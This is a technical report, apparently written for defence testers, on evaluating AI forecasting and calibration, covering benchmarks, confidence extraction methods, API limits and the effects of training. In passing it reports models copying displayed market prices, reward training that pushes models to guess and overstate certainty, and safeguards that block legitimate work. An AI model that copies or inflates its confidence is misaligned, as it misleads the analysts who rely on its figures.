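In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that the superforecasters in the comparison answered once, in July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update. The AI systems have since answered different, newer questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the institute itself says grows less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

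The more serious objection for a tester is that market questions reward copying, because forecasters see the market's price, which is already a good forecast. Good Judgment noted in April that GPT-4.5's predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), calculates that submitting the displayed price unchanged would score about 70.9 on the benchmark's scale, where always answering 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it exactly.

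Dominus's main finding is that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. The comparison is slightly unfair to the entries because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due, while the prompts gave the price from ten days earlier. Against the older price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries (75 percent) did no better than simply copying it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by the company Vaticinus, reaches a similar conclusion about frontier models but finds that superforecasters did add information, based on the only round of human forecasts available.

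This doesn't prove that a given system copies, since two good forecasters will often agree, but it does show that a score means little until the tester knows how the answers in the prompt would have scored by themselves. In a military test, a model that can search the agency's current assessments may likewise repeat an analyst's probability and look well calibrated without having judged anything. The tester should either remove those assessments or score them too and check whether the model improves on them.

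Metaculus avoids part of the problem in FutureEval, its series of tournaments between bots and professional forecasters, by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Both groups answer the same questions in the same season, which also meets Good Judgment's objection to an old human baseline. The score for a yes-or-no question is

$$100\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}\right),$$

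where each $p$ is the probability a team gave to what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team averaged −20.03, which corresponds to giving the true outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points. In the summer round, ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

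### What these scores leave out

The leading entries are forecasting systems rather than chatbots, with software, often called a scaffold, surrounding one or more models. Cassi's system writes sub-questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and date, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final figure. An analyst using a chatbot on a classified network has none of this unless someone has built it.

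Metaculus's *FutureEval* page estimates that a good scaffold helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. Even Metaculus's own simple bots searched the news and combined five forecasts, and the best of them came 18th of 173 in the spring tournament. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized systems. On either estimate, an analyst's chatbot may soon match today's scaffolded systems, but those systems' scores this season can't show that it already does.

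The scaffold also changes the probabilities. Most winning bots in FutureEval adjust the model's forecasts for calibration and set a minimum and maximum. If such a system turned out to be well calibrated, these adjustments might be the reason, and the model without them could still be badly overconfident.

The rankings don't report calibration. FutureEval's score compares two teams, so if both gave 90 percent to events that happened 70 percent of the time, the bots would score zero, just as they would if both teams were perfectly calibrated. ForecastBench's ranking starts from the Brier score, which mixes calibration with resolution. Easy questions also strongly affect the rankings. Dominus found that half the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100 percent. A forecaster can do well on these by agreeing with the market that the outcome is nearly certain.

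EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a calibration study that compared forecasts on about a million resolved questions and contracts with how often the events occurred. The forecasts generally matched those rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. ForecastBench publishes its forecasts, so a tester can make the same comparison for an AI system, and should check conflict questions separately in case they show a similar bias.

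### Outcomes that are secret, late or changed by the warning

Defence questions are harder to score than questions about gasoline prices. If the outcome is classified, someone with the right clearance can settle the question and give the tester only a "yes" or "no". But some outcomes stay unknown for years, and the known ones may be a biased sample. Suppose a model gives each of 100 sites a 70 percent chance of hiding missiles, and 70 of them do. Inspectors eventually confirm all 70, but can rule missiles out at only 10 of the other 30. Of the 80 settled cases, 88 percent are "yes", so a perfectly calibrated model looks underconfident. The tester should report how many questions remain open and recalculate the result twice, counting them all as "yes" and then all as "no". Here that gives a range of 70 to 90 percent, which includes the model's 70 percent.

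Warnings cause a different problem because people act on them and can prevent the predicted attack. Suppose a calibrated model gives an 80 percent chance of attack in each of 100 cases. Commanders respond to 40 of the warnings and prevent 16 of the 32 attacks that would have followed. Only 64 attacks take place, so the model looks overconfident by 16 points.

When a warning could change the outcome, one option is to ask a conditional question, such as whether the brigade will attack by Friday if no reinforcements arrive. The question becomes void if they do arrive, so this method discards the warnings commanders took most seriously. Alexander also lists conditional forecasts among the open challenges for AI, so good results on ordinary questions may not carry over to them. The other option is to ask about something a warning can't change, such as whether the brigade has already received its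 bridging equipment.

There may also be too few similar cases to measure calibration, especially for rare events such as a surprise invasion. Pooling questions from several regions helps, but the pooled result may hide poor calibration in one region. Metaculus gave some related bot questions different weights because their outcomes might not be independent.

### Present facts and replayed cases

Questions about present facts avoid several of these problems. For example, a ship either is or isn't carrying centrifuge parts when the question is asked. A warning can't change that, and an inspection can settle the question within days. Such questions also suit tools that analysts use mainly to query data. But they test how well a model judges its evidence about the present, so a tester should not use them to approve a tool for warnings.

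Replayed cases come closer to that work. The tester gives the model the reports that analysts had on a given date and asks what will happen next. Because the outcomes are already known, hundreds of cases can be ready within weeks, but leakage is a serious risk with any famous crisis. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues cite research in which models told to pretend ignorance did not reliably do so.

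An intelligence agency has an advantage here because its archives contain cases that never became public. A commercial model's training data is unlikely to include their outcomes, unless the model was later trained on the agency's files. The tester can check by asking the same questions without the reports. If the model still scores much better than it would by guessing the base rate, its training data may have included the answers, and the tester should remove those cases.

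The choice of cases matters as much as their secrecy. It is easy to search an archive for the weeks before an attack, but much harder to find the weeks when similar reports came in and nothing happened. A test built only from weeks before attacks would reward a model for predicting an attack every time. If the tester draws dates at random from the whole archive, before looking at what followed, quiet weeks should appear in the test about as often as they do in the archive. The tester can also ask the model a few dozen live questions, whose outcomes are not yet known. If the model does much worse on these than on the archive cases, the archive result is suspect.

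## Getting a confidence figure out of a model

The tester needs a probability from the model for each question. The usual methods are to read the probabilities the model computes for its next token, ask it to state a probability, or ask the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. These methods often give different figures for the same question, and several leading commercial models no longer provide next-token probabilities.

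### Token probabilities

Before it writes each token, a language model computes a raw score $z$ for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a tester asks a model whether an enemy brigade has received its bridging equipment and requests a one-word answer. The model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.54, "yes" 0.08, "No" 0.30, "no" 0.03 and everything else 0.05. The tester adds the spellings together, which gives 0.62 for yes and 0.33 for no, then divides 0.62 by the total of 0.95 to get a 65 percent probability of "yes". Michael and colleagues used this method on multiple-choice answers from GPT-4o. The interface returned only the five most probable tokens, so they counted any option not among those five as zero.

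The method fails for long answers. If each token in a 30-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.04, however sure the model is of the claim. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes the effect of length, but the result still partly measures how predictable the wording is. A better method, called P(True), is to show the model the question with a finished answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability of "true". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) does this by labelling "true" as option A and reading the probability of the token "A".

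Token probabilities also mislead when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer should be C", the model will almost certainly write C next, even if the reasoning was poor. Michael and colleagues had planned to score token probabilities against the outcomes, but found that their prompts biased the probabilities in this way by asking for reasoning first.

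Even for short answers, the figure depends heavily on the text before them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five small open models fixed and measured their token probabilities after different prompts. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the score after the bare question was below accuracy in 18, and the score after the original prompt was above accuracy in all 20. The same model could therefore look underconfident or overconfident on the same answers, depending on the prompt. A tester should read token probabilities in the prompt that the military tool uses.

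### Stated confidence

A tester can ask a model for a probability through any chat window. The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a confidence figure from 0 to 100. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes two alternatives. One asks for two candidate answers with a probability for each. The other asks for a full distribution of probabilities that add up to 1, with "none of the above" taking the remainder on open questions. A model giving a single number can focus on its top answer, whereas a full distribution requires it to divide the total among the possible answers. On yes-or-no questions, the prompt should ask for the probability that the statement is true. The tester should then check that "no" answers come with low figures. On KalshiBench, GPT-5.2's "no" answers mostly did not.

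Models round their figures much as people do. On LifeEval, 91 percent of the chat models' figures and 61 percent of the reasoning models' were multiples of five. Rounding to the nearest five adds at most 0.0006 to the expected Brier score of a calibrated model, so it seldom matters except for rare events, where 1 percent and 5 percent mean very different things.

Clustering at the top of the scale is more serious. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put factual and mathematical questions to five small Qwen2.5 models. Of 15,000 stated figures, 13,121 were 90 or higher. The researchers also offered the models a bet that paid 1 point for a right answer, cost 2 for a wrong one and allowed a pass for 0. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can expect

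$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

points from answering, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above two thirds. Yet in 27 percent of the cases where they stated 90 or more, the models passed. Across all the questions, the stated figure had almost no correlation with the choice to answer or pass (−0.07), and little with a five-step scale of words (0.13).

These models are small by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the same ceiling in models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, which report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time. Larger models can have the problem too. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 percent confidence on both easy and hard tasks. A tester should therefore plot the stated figures before scoring them. If nearly all are above 90 percent, the test can't show how often the model is right when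 it states 60 or 70 percent.

### Overconfidence in a model's own responses

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the conversation presents that answer as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They placed each of the four options either in the model's part of the conversation or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. The table shows how much higher average confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

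| How the researchers measured confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Seven-step scale of words | 27 points | 22 points |

ECE was also higher for the models' own answers. In the open models, the average difference was 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 for the three methods. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced overconfidence but did not remove it. Only one of the four options can be correct, so confidence in them should add up to 100 percent. The total averaged between 198 and 315 percent for the models' own answers, depending on the method, and between 135 and 243 percent for answers presented as the user's.

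The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The models had not chosen these answers, since the researchers inserted all four options, three of them wrong. The prompts for stated percentages also differed in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), so the position of the answer may not explain the whole gap. In stated percentages, the gap ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model. Kim and Kang found a much smaller effect when they didn't tell the model who had written the answer. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4 points more confidence than another model's.

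Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it when asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This requires no retraining, and a developer could build it into a military tool. But a tester should use this method for the main result only if the tool does, because otherwise the measured confidence would be lower than the confidence analysts see.

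### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Models normally pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The tester can ask a question 20 times in separate conversations and use the share of matching answers as a confidence figure.

When the model gives a one-word answer without reasoning, at a temperature of 1, this share estimates the token probability, which is useful if the interface hides the probabilities. When the model reasons first, the share measures how often separate attempts at the problem reach the same conclusion, which a single token probability does not measure.

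Open questions need an extra step because the same answer can appear in many wordings. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024, groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model can judge. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

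Suppose a tester asks a model ten times where the enemy's reserve is and gets ten differently worded answers. Seven place it at the rail depot and three at the airfield. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 2.30, which makes the model look completely uncertain, but grouping the answers by meaning gives 0.61. If all ten meant the same thing, the entropy would be zero. Entropy is not a probability, so the tester can use it to rank answers but not to calculate ECE. To calculate ECE, the tester can use the share of answers in the largest group, here 70 percent.

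According to Ghosh and colleagues, the 2023 and 2024 studies found that semantic entropy detected invented answers better than raw token probabilities did. But semantic entropy cannot detect an error the model makes every time. If the file contains a planted report that the reserve is at the depot, all ten answers may repeat it, and the entropy would then be zero.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) puts the compute for $k$ samples at $k$ times that for a single answer. For a tool that searches files in several steps, the tester can resample one decision or the whole sequence, and the compute needed grows with the number of steps. Resampling only the final answer takes less compute but misses any uncertainty about which documents the search would find.

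### One question, several figures

The brigade question shows how the methods can disagree. All of these numbers are invented.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Token probability, reasoning off | 65 percent for "yes" |
| Token probability after reasoning | 99 percent for whichever answer the reasoning reached |
| Stated confidence | 90 percent in its own answer, in every run |
| 20 runs with reasoning on | 11 "yes" and 9 "no", so 55 percent for "yes" |

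The tester can ignore the 99 percent, which shows only that the model repeated its own conclusion. The gap between 65 and 55 percent may be sampling error, because a share based on 20 runs has a standard error of about 11 points.

The tester can tell that 90 percent is too high without knowing whether the equipment has arrived. If it has, 11 of the 20 answers are right, and if it hasn't, 9 are, so the model is overconfident on this question by at least 35 points. An analyst who asked only once would have received a confident "yes" or "no" largely by chance.

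The tester should collect each kind of figure for every question and score it separately against the outcomes, rather than average the figures or pick the one that seems most sensible. The main result should be the score of the figure that users see, which is usually stated confidence. The other scores can help explain a bad result. If stated confidence is poorly calibrated but agreement across runs is well calibrated, a different prompt or several runs per question might improve the tool. If both are poorly calibrated, the model may lack the information it needs.

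### Which method has worked best

Researchers have disagreed for years about how to get a confidence figure out of a model. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, and found that large models could often judge their own answers. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that in models trained on people's preferences, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues reported that stated confidence tended to be too high and that agreement among sampled answers gave better estimates.

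Newer studies have not found one method to be consistently better. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence usually had a slightly lower ECE than token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) had a lower ECE than stated percentages in all six of their open models. They asked the models about every option, including the three wrong ones, which heavily penalizes a model that states high figures for everything.

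Kim and Kang's experiment suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure confidence. When they read the token probabilities in a different prompt, the method with the lower ECE changed in 8 of 20 cases. The prompt also affected how often a right answer had a higher token score than a wrong one. This happened 57 percent of the time after the bare question, where chance would give 50 percent, and 76 percent of the time in the prompt that had produced the answers. For stated confidence, the figure was 70 percent.

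The strongest case for sampling comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who compared three methods on the same 842 questions. One was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal state.

| Method | ECE | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, in words | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

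Stated confidence had the lowest ECE because, after recalibration, it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28 percent. But it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among sampled answers had twice the ECE, but also twice the resolution and the best Brier score. The models were small and answered questions about facts and mathematics, so sampling may not have the same advantage when a current model reads intelligence reports.

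### What an interface shows in late 2026

Evaluators usually access commercial models through an API, an interface that lets software send prompts to a model. These interfaces no longer consistently provide token probabilities.

| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unavailable, because reasoning is always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Possible only with reasoning off |
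| Claude, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | Unavailable |
| Gemini 3.x | No longer available |
| Open-weight models on the tester's own computers | Available for every token |

The GPT-6 entries are based on OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. Turning reasoning off to get the probabilities is of limited use, because they then describe a different set-up from the one analysts use. The option may also be unreliable. Users in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reported that several GPT-5 models returned a probability for the token they had written but often failed when asked for the alternatives.

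Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists token probabilities among the requests that its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores, and most ignored requests produce no error message. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* also omits token probabilities from its list of features. The evidence on Gemini is weaker because it comes from a reply on Google's developer forum. The reply, to J_Kvt's question in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, describes the missing token probabilities in the 3.x models as an intended change.

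Government clouds often run different models from public clouds. In mid-2026, Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 for Azure Government, its cloud for US agencies, with retirement dates in 2027. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026) reported in January that GPT-5.2 had reached its Secret and Top Secret clouds. In 2025, Microsoft did not support token probabilities for reasoning models on Azure. That restriction would not cover GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. The quickest way to check whether a model returns token probabilities on a particular cloud is to send it a request there.

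Sampling still works through all these interfaces, with some limits. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, users of that model on Amazon's cloud must leave the temperature at 1 or unset. That suits sampling many answers to the same question, but the tester can't lower the temperature to make the answers repeatable. Claude's OpenAI-compatible interface also returns only one answer per request, so 20 samples take 20 requests.

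Whatever method they use, testers outside the developer cannot build a probe like Ghosh and colleagues' without the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Nor can they run the model as it was before preference training, when it may have been better calibrated. With Claude Fable 5, they can get a summary of the reasoning but never the full text.

The model can also change while its name stays the same. Microsoft warns that it will upgrade preview versions on Azure to later ones. According to the October version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, "gpt-5.6" is an alias for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Claude Fable 5 refuses a question, software can automatically retry it on another Claude model, so the test record should show which model answered.

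Hidden system prompts, the instructions a vendor adds before the user's text, are a further problem. Even the open Qwen2.5 and Ministral models in Kim and Kang's study came with default ones, and changes in the instructions moved their token scores most. A military tool may have pages of such text about tone, format and caution, any of which could change the confidence it states.

### A minimum protocol

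A tester who can use a model only through its interface can still produce a result that others can check. The numbers of runs and wordings below are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

1. Use the exact version name instead of an alias, and record the date, reasoning setting and temperature. Repeat a small fixed set of questions every few weeks. If the confidence figures shift by more than they normally vary between runs, the model may have changed and the full test needs repeating.

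2. Fix the prompts before seeing any outcomes, and keep their full text along with the rule that extracts the number from the answer. Report every refusal and unreadable answer. OpenAI warns that GPT-5.6's safeguards against cyber and biological misuse may block legitimate work, so dropping blocked questions could remove a whole subject from the test.

3. Ask each question about ten times in new conversations, but base the margin of error on the number of questions, since repeated answers add no new outcomes.

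4. Write at least three versions of each question and have a person check that they mean the same thing. Report how much the figures vary between versions. If a change of wording moves the average by 15 points, a claim that the model is overconfident by 5 means little.

5. Test the deployed tool with its own system prompt, document search and settings, and let it search again on every run. Save the documents it finds. Testing the bare model as well can show whether a problem comes from the model or from the software around it, but only the test of the whole tool measures the confidence that analysts will see.

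## Checking what training did to a model's confidence

A test of the whole tool can show that it is overconfident without showing why. One possible reason is the model's training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text (pretraining). They then train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program marks as correct. A defence contractor may train it further on military documents. Any of these steps can change the model's confidence, so a good calibration result for a commercial model may not hold for a military version of it.

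### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Pretraining minimizes logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a share $q$ of similar passages continue with "yes" and the rest with "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability $p$, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

The expected log loss is lowest when the model's probability $p$ equals the true probability $q$. If $q$ is 0.7, the loss is 0.61 when $p$ is 0.7, 0.76 when $p$ is 0.9 and 1.39 when $p$ is 0.99, so overconfidence increases the loss.

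In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole answers. They consider scaling up or down the probability of every answer more likely than some threshold, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. If a small change like this would lower the loss, training could still improve the model by making it more or less confident in those answers. Once training has found a minimum, little of this miscalibration should remain. The argument covers only one threshold, so it guarantees less than a low ECE would.

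Experiments have mostly found base models to be well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that this holds for the meanings of their answers, even in models with a billion parameters or fewer. The paper's theory predicts such calibration only when models answer without writing out their reasoning, which is a serious limit because many tools now reason by default.

Pretraining also calibrates a model to its training text, which can be wrong about the world. If most documents repeat a false range for a missile, the model minimizes its loss by repeating it too. A calibrated model can also still invent answers. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should be expected to invent at least 20 percent of birthdays. A model with no information about a colonel's birthday could be perfectly calibrated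 by spreading its probability evenly over the year, but it would still answer with one definite date.

### Before and after, from GPT-4 to open models

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the ECE of the model's token probabilities rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after the later training. The second figure is an average gap of about seven percentage points between confidence and accuracy, which is small compared with many of the results for newer models. The comparison covers only one older model answering questions with four options.

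Outsiders can repeat the comparison only on open models, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did with six from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On MMLU, the average ECE of the token probabilities was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned versions. It rose to 0.22 in the chat format that these versions normally run in. Accuracy improved by about five points in all. The increase in ECE varied too much for the average to be a good guide to any one model, from 0.05 for the larger Llama model to 0.36 for the smaller Gemma model.

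The tuned versions had gone through several kinds of training, and this comparison can't separate their effects. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* comes closer to doing so by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. One was the base model, one had only supervised fine-tuning, and one also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B across seven benchmarks. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to the rewards its answers earn. The paper likewise concludes that supervised training tends to produce calibration and rewards produce overconfidence. It also found that a round of supervised training after reinforcement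 learning can restore calibration while keeping the gains in performance.

The explanation makes sense, because supervised fine-tuning still uses logarithmic loss. But both studies used small models, and the results of supervised training depend on its examples. If every example gives a firm answer, the loss is lowest for a model that always answers firmly, even on subjects it knows little about.

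### How rewards produce overconfidence

A right-or-wrong reward favours certainty for the same reason that Li and colleagues' score for forecasts of the Iran war did. If "yes" is the right answer in 70 percent of similar cases, a model earns more points by always saying "yes" than by saying it 70 percent of the time. Training on this reward therefore pushes the token probability of "yes" towards 1, even though the reward doesn't measure confidence. Developers can limit the effect by penalizing large departures from the earlier model.

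Something similar happens in preference training. If 70 percent of people prefer one answer to another, a model that matched their preferences would favour it by 70 to 30. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes how training tends to overshoot that ratio, a problem known as preference collapse. On multiple-choice questions, the model then puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct. The preference-trained models in the study had ECEs of 0.14 to 0.20.

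Preference collapse concerns token probabilities, so it doesn't explain why a model would write "95 percent". *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. Many developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. Leng and colleagues took pairs of chosen and rejected answers and made two copies of each answer, adding a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher score, even for rejected answers.

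They also compared two language models before and after preference training on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The models' stated confidence was spread over the scale before the training and mostly near the top afterwards. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Preference data rarely include confidence scores, so the reward models may have extrapolated from a general preference for assertive writing.

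Right-or-wrong marking creates a different problem, because it makes a guess worth more than an admission of ignorance. Suppose an analyst asks where the enemy's reserve is, and the model's best guess has a 30 percent chance of being right. The guess earns 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

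$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs three points, and the guess about the reserve is worth $0.3 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They argue that developers favour models that do well on such tests, and so favour models that guess. That is plausible, but the review covers how benchmarks are marked and doesn't show how much they contribute to any model's overconfidence.

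### Does stated confidence escape the damage?

The strongest evidence that preference training doesn't simply worsen calibration comes from Tian and colleagues. They found that after this training, models' stated confidence often had about half the expected calibration error of the models' own probabilities. A buyer might conclude that preference training does little harm as long as users see only the stated confidence.

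After training, a model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than its damaged token probabilities and still be worse than it was before training. In the six models tested by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the average expected calibration error of stated percentages was 0.39 in the base versions and 0.61 in the tuned versions with the chat format. Questions about wrong options inflate both figures, but the questions were the same before and after training, and all six models got worse.

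Results for frontier models are mixed. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that these two reasoning models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Later training evidently doesn't have to make each new model's calibration worse, although the comparison doesn't show why these two improved.

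*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) is more discouraging. It tested six frontier models on a narrow task, judging an author's age from a text. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence did differ reliably between models, so a high figure was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. This is only one unusual task, and without results from the base models, we can't tell how much of the problem came from later training.

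### Rewarding calibration

If rewards cause overconfidence, a different reward might reduce it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a stated probability $q$ that the answer is right. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score. A correct answer at 90 percent earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90 percent loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10 percent loses only 0.01. If the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the average reward simplifies to

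$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model earns the highest expected reward by stating $q = p$. That reward is $p^2$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. The Brier term alone would not ensure this, because a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic penalty brings the problem back. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, stated with 50 percent confidence, would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence.

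Damani and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B using HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to judge incomplete evidence, as an analyst does. The table compares the base model, a version trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards and a version trained with the Brier term. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

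| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model's stated confidence was very poorly calibrated; pretraining calibrates token probabilities, not the percentages a model writes. Training with ordinary rewards improved the ECE on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose. A model that is right 63 percent of the time and always claims certainty has an ECE of 0.37, so the trained model probably claimed near certainty on almost every question. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and the ECE rose to 0.46, which is also what a model would get by always claiming certainty.

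The Brier term nearly eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar datasets the ECE was still 0.21, which is far too high to trust the model's stated confidence. When Damani and colleagues instead prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a figure, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained three small Qwen and Gemma models with several rewards. Models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident, while two rewards based on the Brier score produced good calibration. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) worked with longer passages and used rewards based on how well calibrated a reader's probabilities were after reading the text. This method had a lower ECE than the alternatives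 and still used a range of confidence levels. The evaluation used simulated readers, so the method would need a trial with real officers before anyone relied on it for staff documents.

Leng and colleagues kept preference training but corrected the reward. One of their methods retrains the reward model to score high confidence higher on chosen answers and low confidence higher on rejected ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered the ECE of a Llama model by 6.4 points compared with ordinary preference training and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. But the method relies on people's choices to indicate which answers are true, so if raters like a fluent but false assessment, it rewards the model for expressing high confidence in that assessment.

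Xiao and colleagues' calibration-aware fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so it suits a contractor without the earlier versions. It trains the model on questions and answers from a particular field. To control confidence directly, it can also group questions by the model's confidence, measure accuracy in each group and adjust the model's probabilities towards that accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from between 0.14 and 0.20 to between 0.02 and 0.07. Xiao and colleagues also argue that once fine-tuning takes a model past a critical level of accuracy, further gains in accuracy worsen its calibration. That level depends on the best calibrated model anyone could build with current methods, so a contractor can't look it up and has to measure calibration during training.

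### Models adapted for defence

The US Army has adapted open models because general ones struggled with its jargon. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) describes three generations of TRACLM, a family of models from The Research and Analysis Center at Army Futures Command. Each generation did better on Army tasks than the last. The center also built MilBench, a framework for measuring how much a model knows about the Army.

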